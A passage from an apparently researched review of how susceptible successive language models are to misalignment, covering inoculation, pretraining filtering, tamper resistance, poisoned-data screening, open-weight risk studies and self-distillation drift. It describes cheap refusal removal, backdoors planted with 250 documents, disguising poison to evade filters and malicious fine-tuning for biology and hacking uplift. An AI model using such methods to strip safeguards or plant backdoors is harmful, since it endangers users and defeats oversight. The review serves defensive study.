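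In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the inoculation prompt with a small set of added weights. They train these weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach them while the model learns its task, then remove them. The method works even for traits that no prompt can bring out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to write it. It also left fewer and weaker accidental cues than inoculation prompting. The margins of error were wide.

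All of these methods work only if the person training the model uses them. Someone who downloads open weights to misalign them will leave the inoculation out. A company could add an inoculation prompt to everything its fine-tuning customers upload, but an attacker who guessed the wording could then type it to bring out the misaligned behavior.

### Removing dangerous material from pretraining

A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious cannot explain how to do it, even if it becomes willing to. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering documents about dangerous biology out of their pretraining data. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, between 8% and 9% of the total. The other used the same list, but in the last stage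 of pretraining a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so the compute required would deter few people. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, because the biology texts came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

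Models trained on filtered data can still use information given to them in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when they were given a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Fine-tuning combined with such a text defeated every defence in the study.

All of those models were the same size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering on models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. The paper compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. It measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. At the largest size, an unfiltered model matched the document-filtered model with about 1/30 of its compute, and the token-filtered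 model with less than 1/7,000. Both gaps grew with model size.

The retraining results are less encouraging, because larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining compute, to recover the medical knowledge. That share fell more slowly for filtered models than for models treated with unlearning, which tries to scramble knowledge after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning.

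The attack takes less compute on a newer model only if the share of pretraining compute needed for recovery falls faster than pretraining compute grows. If a model uses 100 times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor and the share drops from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs ten times as much compute as before.

Filtering reduces the damage a misaligned model can do, but it doesn't necessarily make the model harder to misalign, which is what the forecast is about. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

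### Teaching good behaviour earlier

If safety training is easy to undo because it comes late and is brief, moving some of it into pretraining might help. So far, the evidence that this protects models against later fine-tuning is discouraging. In 2025, Pratyush Maini and colleagues pretrained models with safety in mind. O'Brien and colleagues attacked these models and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than ordinary ones, and that prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour made them misbehave.

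In a later study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, to train a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these documents, AI systems behave well except in a special quarantine mode, marked by a new token. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with prompts that placed it in that mode.

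Outside quarantine mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts without the documents. On other tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about equally well on the other tests. Telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode", without the special token, raised its rates to 51% and 37%, which removed nearly all of the benefit.

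Training on these documents is one of the few measures tested at several model sizes, and its effect showed no steady trend. The documents did little at 30 billion parameters, worked at 120 billion, and had mixed results at 550 billion. The researchers had tuned the recipe only for the middle size, so the pattern may reflect tuning more than size. The 120-billion-parameter model was also more misaligned after training on 1.8 billion tokens of documents than after 300 million. This is probably because the documents contain many examples of AI misbehaviour, and a model may learn the examples better than the condition attached to them.

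### Weights built to resist retraining

Other researchers have tried to protect the finished weights. In circuit breaking, the developer trains small added matrices so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to those it produced before. This is meant to leave the model unable to process such text, which should be harder to reverse than trained refusals.

In the filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking protected well against prompts but poorly against training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, so a customer could remove the protection by accident. O'Brien and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo existing methods of this kind.

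The strongest result for tamper resistance is that models trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps of retraining. A combined attack still defeated those models, which is the most serious failure in these experiments. Both results concern what models know. Nothing tested made a model's refusals survive a comparable amount of retraining, and most of the fine-tuning attacks behind the forecast remove refusals.

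### Finding 250 documents among billions

Screening the data looks like the simplest defence against poisoning, but it is hard when an attack needs so few documents. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor and 100 did not. To be safe against that attack, a filter has to let through no more than 100. If the attacker plants $P$ documents, the share it must catch is

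$$d = 1 - \frac{100}{P}$$

| Poisoned documents planted | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |
| 250,000 | 99.96% |

If a filter catches 90% of the poison, an attacker has to plant ten times as much to get the same amount through. By the earlier estimate for public comment sections, that means trying to post on about 1.9 million web pages instead of 190,000. This is an obstacle for one person, but less of one for someone with automated accounts.

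At this scale, the filter would flag too many documents to check by hand. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 9 billion documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If the filter caught 225 of 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, it would flag about 9 million clean documents, and only about one flagged document in 40,000 would be poisoned. The developer could still delete everything flagged, since losing 0.1% of the corpus would do little harm. But the developer would probably never learn that someone had attacked the model, or what the trigger was.

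The calculation also assumes that the filter catches each document independently. But attackers can write all their documents in one style that they have already tested against similar filters, and the detection rate could then be close to zero. Filtering out dangerous knowledge is easier, because a model needs a great deal of text to learn a subject like medicine, so a few missed documents matter less than they do with a backdoor. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work well if they set it to remove more text and used enough pretraining compute.

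Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to examine row by row. Chen and colleagues gave a classifier the signals from their alignment forecaster, and it caught harmful examples missed by both OpenAI's fine-tuning filter and the same classifier without those signals. A model given the whole dataset can also detect a pattern, such as steady flattery, that looks harmless in any single row. In open conversation, however, it was unclear whether removing such rows helped.

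### Lower level or flatter slope

A measure can reduce susceptibility by a fixed amount at every model size, which lowers a generation's susceptibility but not the rate at which it rises with size. Or it can remove a fixed share, which lowers both. Distinguishing the two requires tests at more than one size. Suppose a measure cuts a model's susceptibility from 0.40 to 0.10, and that a tenfold increase in size would add 0.145 without it, as in the earlier calculation. The larger model would score 0.545 without the measure, 0.245 if the measure removes a fixed 0.30, and 0.136 if it removes three quarters.

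The lower learning rate and inoculation prompting both reduce misalignment for whoever uses them, but their effect on the trend is unknown. Screening multiplies the number of poisoned documents an attacker has to plant by a constant. If the number that must get through stays the same at every model size, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, screening helps a large model as much as a small one.

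Early stopping seems more likely to flatten the trend with model size, at least for insecure code. There, misalignment was concentrated in the largest models, and stopping in time left no affected run significantly different from its control. For medical advice, where misalignment rose most steeply with size, early stopping meant giving up most of the training.

Filtering pretraining data has the best evidence of a benefit that grows with model size, but that evidence concerns dangerous knowledge. The most direct signs that trends in willingness to misbehave can change come from Gemma 2, whose larger models were less susceptible than its smaller ones, and from a many-shot defence that flattened the effect of extra examples in one small model. A developer could learn more by applying one measure to every size in a model family, tuning it separately for each, and then paying someone to try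 to undo it.

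## What the forecast means for fine-tuning services, open weights and continual learning

After building a model, a developer can let customers fine-tune it, publish its weights, or keep updating it from use. All three become riskier if each new model is easier to misalign, but by different amounts, because the developer gives up a different amount of control in each case. Each case also depends most on a different one of the forecast's four quantities: susceptibility, poison count, attacker cost and expected harm.

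| Decision | What the developer still controls | Can it undo the decision? | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling fine-tuning | Training data, settings, the finished model | Yes | Number of bad examples an attack needs |
| Publishing weights | Nothing after release | No | Harm the model can do once misaligned |
| Continual learning | Training data, pace of updates, checks | Yes, if it keeps old copies | Susceptibility to each update |

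### Fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning sees the customer's data before training. It can limit the number of training steps, test the tuned model before handing it over, watch how the customer uses it, and switch it off. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this kind of central control.

For deliberate attacks, the poison count matters most because the provider's filter screens individual examples. In Souly and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a backdoor needed about 30 examples in a dataset of 1,000, so a filter that misses 10% would force the attacker to upload about 300. If the next model needed only 15, the attacker could upload 150, and the provider would have to halve the miss rate to 5% to bring the number back to 300. As with pretraining data, a lower overall miss rate doesn't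 help if the attacker has found a disguise that the filter always misses.

Testing the tuned model is a second defence. It works however few examples the attack needed, but only if the behaviour shows up in the test, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger won't. Narrow tests may also miss ordinary damage. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends repeating the safety tests after harmless fine-tuning in every language the model will serve, including those absent from the training data. It also recommends scoring answers to harmless prompts with the same automatic judge, because fine-tuning can change how the judge scores a model's answers. As a simple repair, it suggests adding five copies each of a few dozen of the original model's refusals to the training data, then measuring whether the model has started refusing too much.

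Hossain and colleagues found some evidence that hardening a model helps against small doses of harmful fine-tuning. They limited an attack to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful, then searched for its most damaging settings. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-8B reached 0.56 without protection and 0.07 with a defence called Booster, which they had tuned against that attack. Booster only reduced the Llama 3 8B base model's score from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison still scored at least 0.82. A fine-tuning provider can limit its customers to small doses, so it might benefit from a defence like this, even though the defence does almost nothing to protect published weights.

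### OpenAI's withdrawal, and what outsiders can still test

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company announced the closure on May 7, 2026, and from that day barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On July 2 it cut off organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, and it has already retired some of these. The page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

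*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. It added that prompting had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so fewer customers needed to fine-tune. The quoted passages are not evidence that OpenAI expected newer models to be easier to misalign.

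The service had also fallen behind OpenAI's releases. A customer wrote in the company's forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for ordinary fine-tuning, and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI scheduled o4-mini's shutdown for October 2026. Sawers reports that OpenAI will add no new models during the wind-down. In May 2026, customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

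This matters for the forecast because outsiders did much of the research on closed models through OpenAI's service. For example, Betley and colleagues used it to misalign GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues included GPT-4.1 in their forecasting benchmark. To measure a trend across generations, researchers have to fine-tune a model and its successor on the same dataset at the same dose. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra unless the company grants special access. After January, outsiders will still be able to query the GPT-4.1 models they have already tuned, but they won't be able to tune more models to test a new dataset or a smaller dose.

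Public evidence will therefore come mostly from open models. These are not far behind closed models in capability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that one leading Chinese model lagged by about eight months in April 2026. But susceptibility also depends on a developer's training recipe, as the reversed trend in Gemma 2 suggests, and a closed model's recipe could make it much less or much more susceptible than an open model of equal ability. A closed developer could provide the missing evidence by fine-tuning each new model on the same few datasets and publishing the scores beside those of its predecessor.

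### Open weights and the gpt-oss study

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) observes that a developer selling access to a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these abilities, so it has to estimate the worst that other people could do with the model before releasing them.

OpenAI attempted this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then applied what they call malicious fine-tuning to the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters.

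The first part used further reinforcement learning to bring the refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero, and the model kept its ability on a test of difficult science questions. The second part tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and computer security. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and web browsing, and for computer security, on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

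They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. It also scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing, another open model.

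In computer security, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 throughout. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals could not have helped, because gpt-oss had never refused the security tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to reach a 75% success rate. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

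According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to publish.

Under this design, the decision hardly depends on the model's susceptibility. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker would succeed in removing the refusals, then tested what the model could do without them, so the capability results would have been the same if gpt-oss had been twice as easy to misalign.

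The study could have missed the true worst case because its training data was fairly small, its tools were simple, and most of its biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The comparison with other open models probably overstates the studied model's added risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious fine-tuning and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

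They also warn against judging each release only by the risk it adds. If developers published any model no more than 5% more dangerous than the best existing open one, fifteen releases at that limit would more than double the danger, even though each passed the test. A fixed limit on absolute capability, like OpenAI's High level, guards against this if the developer keeps to it even after competitors have published something close.

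### Open models a year later

By mid-2026, the leading open models were more capable than gpt-oss. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

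In July 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, published an assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model whose weights Moonshot AI planned to release later that month. On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average.

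The assessments also found that safeguards did little to block offensive tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but that a few repeated attempts overcame its refusals. For hacking at least, an attacker using these models would have had little need to misalign them.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Even where refusals work, removing them from an open model has been cheap for years. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of several models with less than $200 and one graphics card. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites another experiment from the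 same period that needed about a hundred examples.

*Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that the computing needed fell from hundreds of hours on one graphics card in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For comparison, pretraining one of the older models took more than a hundred years of such time. The decline is real but says little about susceptibility. The 2022 figure is an estimate for ordinary fine-tuning, which took 24 hours for a model with 7 billion parameters:

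$$\frac{65}{7} \times 24 \approx 223 \text{ hours}$$

for one with 65 billion. The comparison also matches models by ability, and by 2024 a model with 8 billion parameters scored about as well as the 65-billion one had. Smaller models and better methods could account for the whole decline even if no model had become easier to misalign.

Recent tests show that small open models already have little resistance to attack. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, searching for the most damaging settings each time. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model, including five that other researchers had hardened, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under its worst attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

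In preliminary tests, larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones. Hossain and colleagues used 64 harmful examples to raise Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86 and Qwen3-8B's to 0.81. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.83. Under a different attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. The larger model scored higher in the first two comparisons, which fits the forecast, but the score also rewards specific and convincing answers, which larger models write better.

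### Does a further fall in the cost matter?

These results support the common argument that the decision to publish a model's weights should depend on what the model can do. If anyone can remove the refusals for $200, it makes little difference whether removing them from the next model costs $100. A score of 0.86 can rise by at most a sixth before it reaches 1, while a model's ability to do harm has no such limit. On AISI's simulated network, the average progress of the best open model tested rose by more than half between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which came out about a month apart.

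The argument is strong for a determined attacker with some skill but weaker for casual users, whose main obstacle was never money. According to a public radio report from WYSU (2026), removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier and more popular. The difficulty was therefore still deterring people years after Lermen and colleagues showed that the computing cost less than $200. Better tools then reduced the skill required, and those tools work on old models too. A trend toward newer models being easier to misalign could add to this effect, but probably not by much.

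The argument also applies only to people who want to remove refusals. Other forms of induced misalignment are not already at their ceiling, so the trend still matters for them.

A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on carelessly chosen data may misalign it by accident, but it won't search for the settings that cause harm. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness, though they chose the most harmful settings in these tests too, so a typical customer should see less damage. If each generation of models is more susceptible, the same carelessness will produce more misaligned products. The provider of a fine-tuning service could test for misalignment or stop training early, but the publisher of open weights can only give advice.

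If an attacker gets a backdoor into the pretraining data, every copy of the weights will contain it. A closed developer that discovers the backdoor can replace the model within days. An open developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies will stay in use, and their owners' later training may or may not make the backdoor fade. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with model size. If that number fell in later generations, or if larger models kept backdoors longer, the publisher of a large open model would have more reason to screen its data and to delay release while it looked for backdoors.

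### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

Because a developer can't recall weights, it also has to consider methods that appear after release. Let $A(s)$ be the cost of the cheapest attack that becomes available at time $s$. For open weights, the cost to an attacker at a later time $t$ is

$$A_{\text{open}}(t) = \min_{s \le t} A(s)$$

The cost of misaligning an open-weight model can fall but never rise. If a new method cuts it from $200 to $10, it stays at $10 or less for as long as anyone has a copy of the weights. The developer of a closed model can change the safeguards and push the cost back up.

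A test on the day of release therefore gives only an upper limit on the future cost. It can also underestimate future harm, because better tools can make an old model more useful. In Wallace and colleagues' biology experiments, much of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the web browser.

The forecast about generations compares an old model with a new one under the same attack, but a publisher of open weights needs to know how attacks on one fixed model will improve. Those attacks have steadily come to require fewer resources, and that trend would continue even if new models became less susceptible. A developer that expected newer models to be less susceptible would still be unwise to rely on refusals in a model it was about to publish.

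### Models that keep learning

With continual learning, the developer itself does the further training, often with little human attention to each example. Few companies seem to do this with models in use. Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, quoted by Sawers, says the coding companies Cursor and Cognition belong to a small elite that runs continuous reinforcement learning against its own production environments. Voss says everyone else improves the prompts, tools and feedback loops around the model. This leaves the weights fixed, so mistakes don't build up in them.

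Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that misalignment can build up without anyone supplying bad answers. They studied self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra piece of text, and the student learns to give the same answer without it. This can be useful when, for example, the extra text is a user's correction, because the student learns to behave as though it had already received the correction.

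In the main version of the experiment, each update had four steps:

1. The researchers gave the model one of 20 harmful requests, together with a harmless cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". At the start, the model refused these requests or answered safely.
2. The model wrote an answer.
3. They adjusted the weights so that the model, without the cue, would give each token of that answer nearly the same probability as it had with the cue.
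4. The updated model then became the teacher for the next update.

Written out, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the request, $f$ the cue, $y_{<t}$ the answer up to token $t$, and $\pi$ the model's probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

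Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests outside the training set. With the cue "Excellent", the share answered rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. The Qwen model had been trained on the 20 requests six times, for a total of 120 updates. Its scores in mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so a developer that checked only those abilities would not have noticed the change.

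In control experiments, the cue "Do not help with my request" did not raise compliance. Compliance also did not rise when the researchers trained the model in the ordinary way on the teacher's first 20 safe answers, or when they kept the original model as the teacher throughout. The damage therefore seems to require the loop in which each changed model teaches the next.

In a second version of the experiment, which was closer to real use, a smaller model replaced the fixed cue. It played a friendly user who gave positive feedback, and it had instructions to accept refusals. Compliance in Qwen3 14B still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the effect on their own, but harmless requests that the researchers selected for their predicted influence on the model did. In one such run, Qwen3 14B's compliance reached 83%.

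### The effect of size in self-distillation

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the main experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They report that misalignment rose more in larger models. It fell slightly in the smallest model and rose in the largest by 64 percentage points on the set of 440 requests and by 65 points on a second test. The paper gives these differences as percentages.

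This is one of the clearer size trends within a single family, though it flattens near the top. Qwen3 14B had already risen 66 points, from 31% to 97%, so the 32B model did no worse than the 14B on the 440 requests. Both were close to the maximum. Smaller models also complied more often before training, which left them less room to get worse, but that can't explain the fall in the smallest model.

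The researchers chose the saved copy of each model that scored as most misaligned on a separate set of questions, after discarding copies that had begun to produce nonsense. The results therefore show how bad the process can get, not what a developer would see at an arbitrary stopping point. They also come from one cue and from training only on harmful requests. When three quarters of the 20 requests were harmless, compliance in Qwen3 14B rose to 72% in the main version but fell to 14% in the version where the model writes its answer without seeing the cue.

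Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that larger models respond more strongly to text in the prompt, so a cue shifts their probabilities further and the student has more to copy in each round. Most of the change was in the first few tokens of an answer, where a model either begins a refusal or does not. If the hypothesis is right, the trend could continue in stronger models, because developers deliberately improve how well models respond to the prompt. The researchers have not tested models above 32 billion parameters or updates that teach a useful skill such as coding.

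### How small shifts add up, and which checks would catch them

A simple model shows how harmful compliance could grow unnoticed. Suppose the odds that a model answers a harmful request start at 1 to 1,000, and that each update multiplies them by 1.02. After $n$ updates,

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1.02^n}{1{,}000}$$

| Updates | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 117 | 1% |
| 233 | 9% |
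| 350 | 51% |
| 500 | 95% |

No single update changes the rate by more than about half a percentage point. A test of 440 requests has a margin of error of nearly five points either way when the rate is 50%, so a developer that compared each version only with the previous one could approve all 500 updates.

Comparing every version with the original model would reveal the problem much sooner. The original would answer fewer than one of the 440 requests on average, while the model after 233 updates would answer about 40. The developer should also limit the total change since release. A more sensitive check would track the probability of a harmful answer, which can rise before the model gives one, as it did in many-shot prompting.

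These checks find only the behaviours that the developer tests for, and an attacker who supplies feedback over many updates could gradually build a backdoor whose trigger the tests don't include. Users also interact with versions released between checks, which the developer has not tested. The developer can restore an earlier copy after finding a fault, but it can't undo what the faulty model has already done. If each customer has a separately updated model, the number of checks grows with the number of customers.

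Keeping the original model as the teacher prevented the effect in self-distillation, but it limits what the model can learn, since the teacher never improves. A compromise would be to replace the teacher with a newer version of the model only after that version has passed a full set of safety tests.

### One model under three trends

This example uses invented figures for a developer that has finished a new model and must make decisions about fine-tuning services, open weights and continual learning. If the trend is flat, the new model is as easy to misalign as its predecessor. If the trend is rising, each bad example or update has about twice the effect it had on the predecessor, and if the trend is falling, it has about half.

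The developer's filter misses 10% of bad examples, and its account reviews stop anyone who has uploaded 1,000 of them, so at most 100 can reach the model. Elsewhere, 1,000 companies will fine-tune the open weights on flawed data. The developer also plans to update its own version every day and run a full safety test after every 100 updates.

| | Rising | Flat | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples a fine-tuning attack needs | 60 | 120 | 240 |
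| Share the filter can safely miss | Under 6% | Under 12% | Under 24% |
| Cost of removing refusals from open weights | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| Companies that misalign the model by accident | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Updates until it answers 1% of harmful requests | 59 | 117 | 233 |

Whether to open the fine-tuning service depends on whether models are becoming easier to misalign. If they are not, the existing filter keeps out enough bad examples and the service can open. If they are, 100 bad examples are more than enough for an attack, and the developer has to improve the filter, limit accounts to 500 uploaded examples instead of 1,000, or admit only vetted customers.

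The trend hardly affects the decision about open weights. None of the three prices would stop a serious attacker, so the developer has to assume that some users will remove the refusals. Whether the trend is falling or rising, the developer should keep the weights closed if malicious fine-tuning shows that the model could give dangerous help. If the model could not, deliberate misuse is no reason to withhold them. The trend does change the number of accidents, from 50 to 200. That increase is a reason to publish safer fine-tuning instructions and a set of tests with the weights, and it might justify withholding the weights if the benefits of release were small.

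For continual learning, the trend determines how often to test. Testing after every 100 updates is just often enough under the flat trend and more than often enough under the falling one. Under the rising trend, the model would pass the 1% limit after 59 days and be at about 5% by the first test. Testing every 50 updates would solve this for one shared model. If the developer had planned a separate model for each customer, the cost of twice as many tests might lead it to store what it learns about each customer in prompts instead.

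A developer usually won't know in advance which column applies. For fine-tuning, it can find out cheaply by training its old and new models on the same bad datasets at several doses. Until it has the results, it can assume the trend is rising when it sets limits on its fine-tuning service and continual-learning updates, then relax those limits if they prove too cautious. It can also delay releasing open weights, but it can't add restrictions after it has published them.
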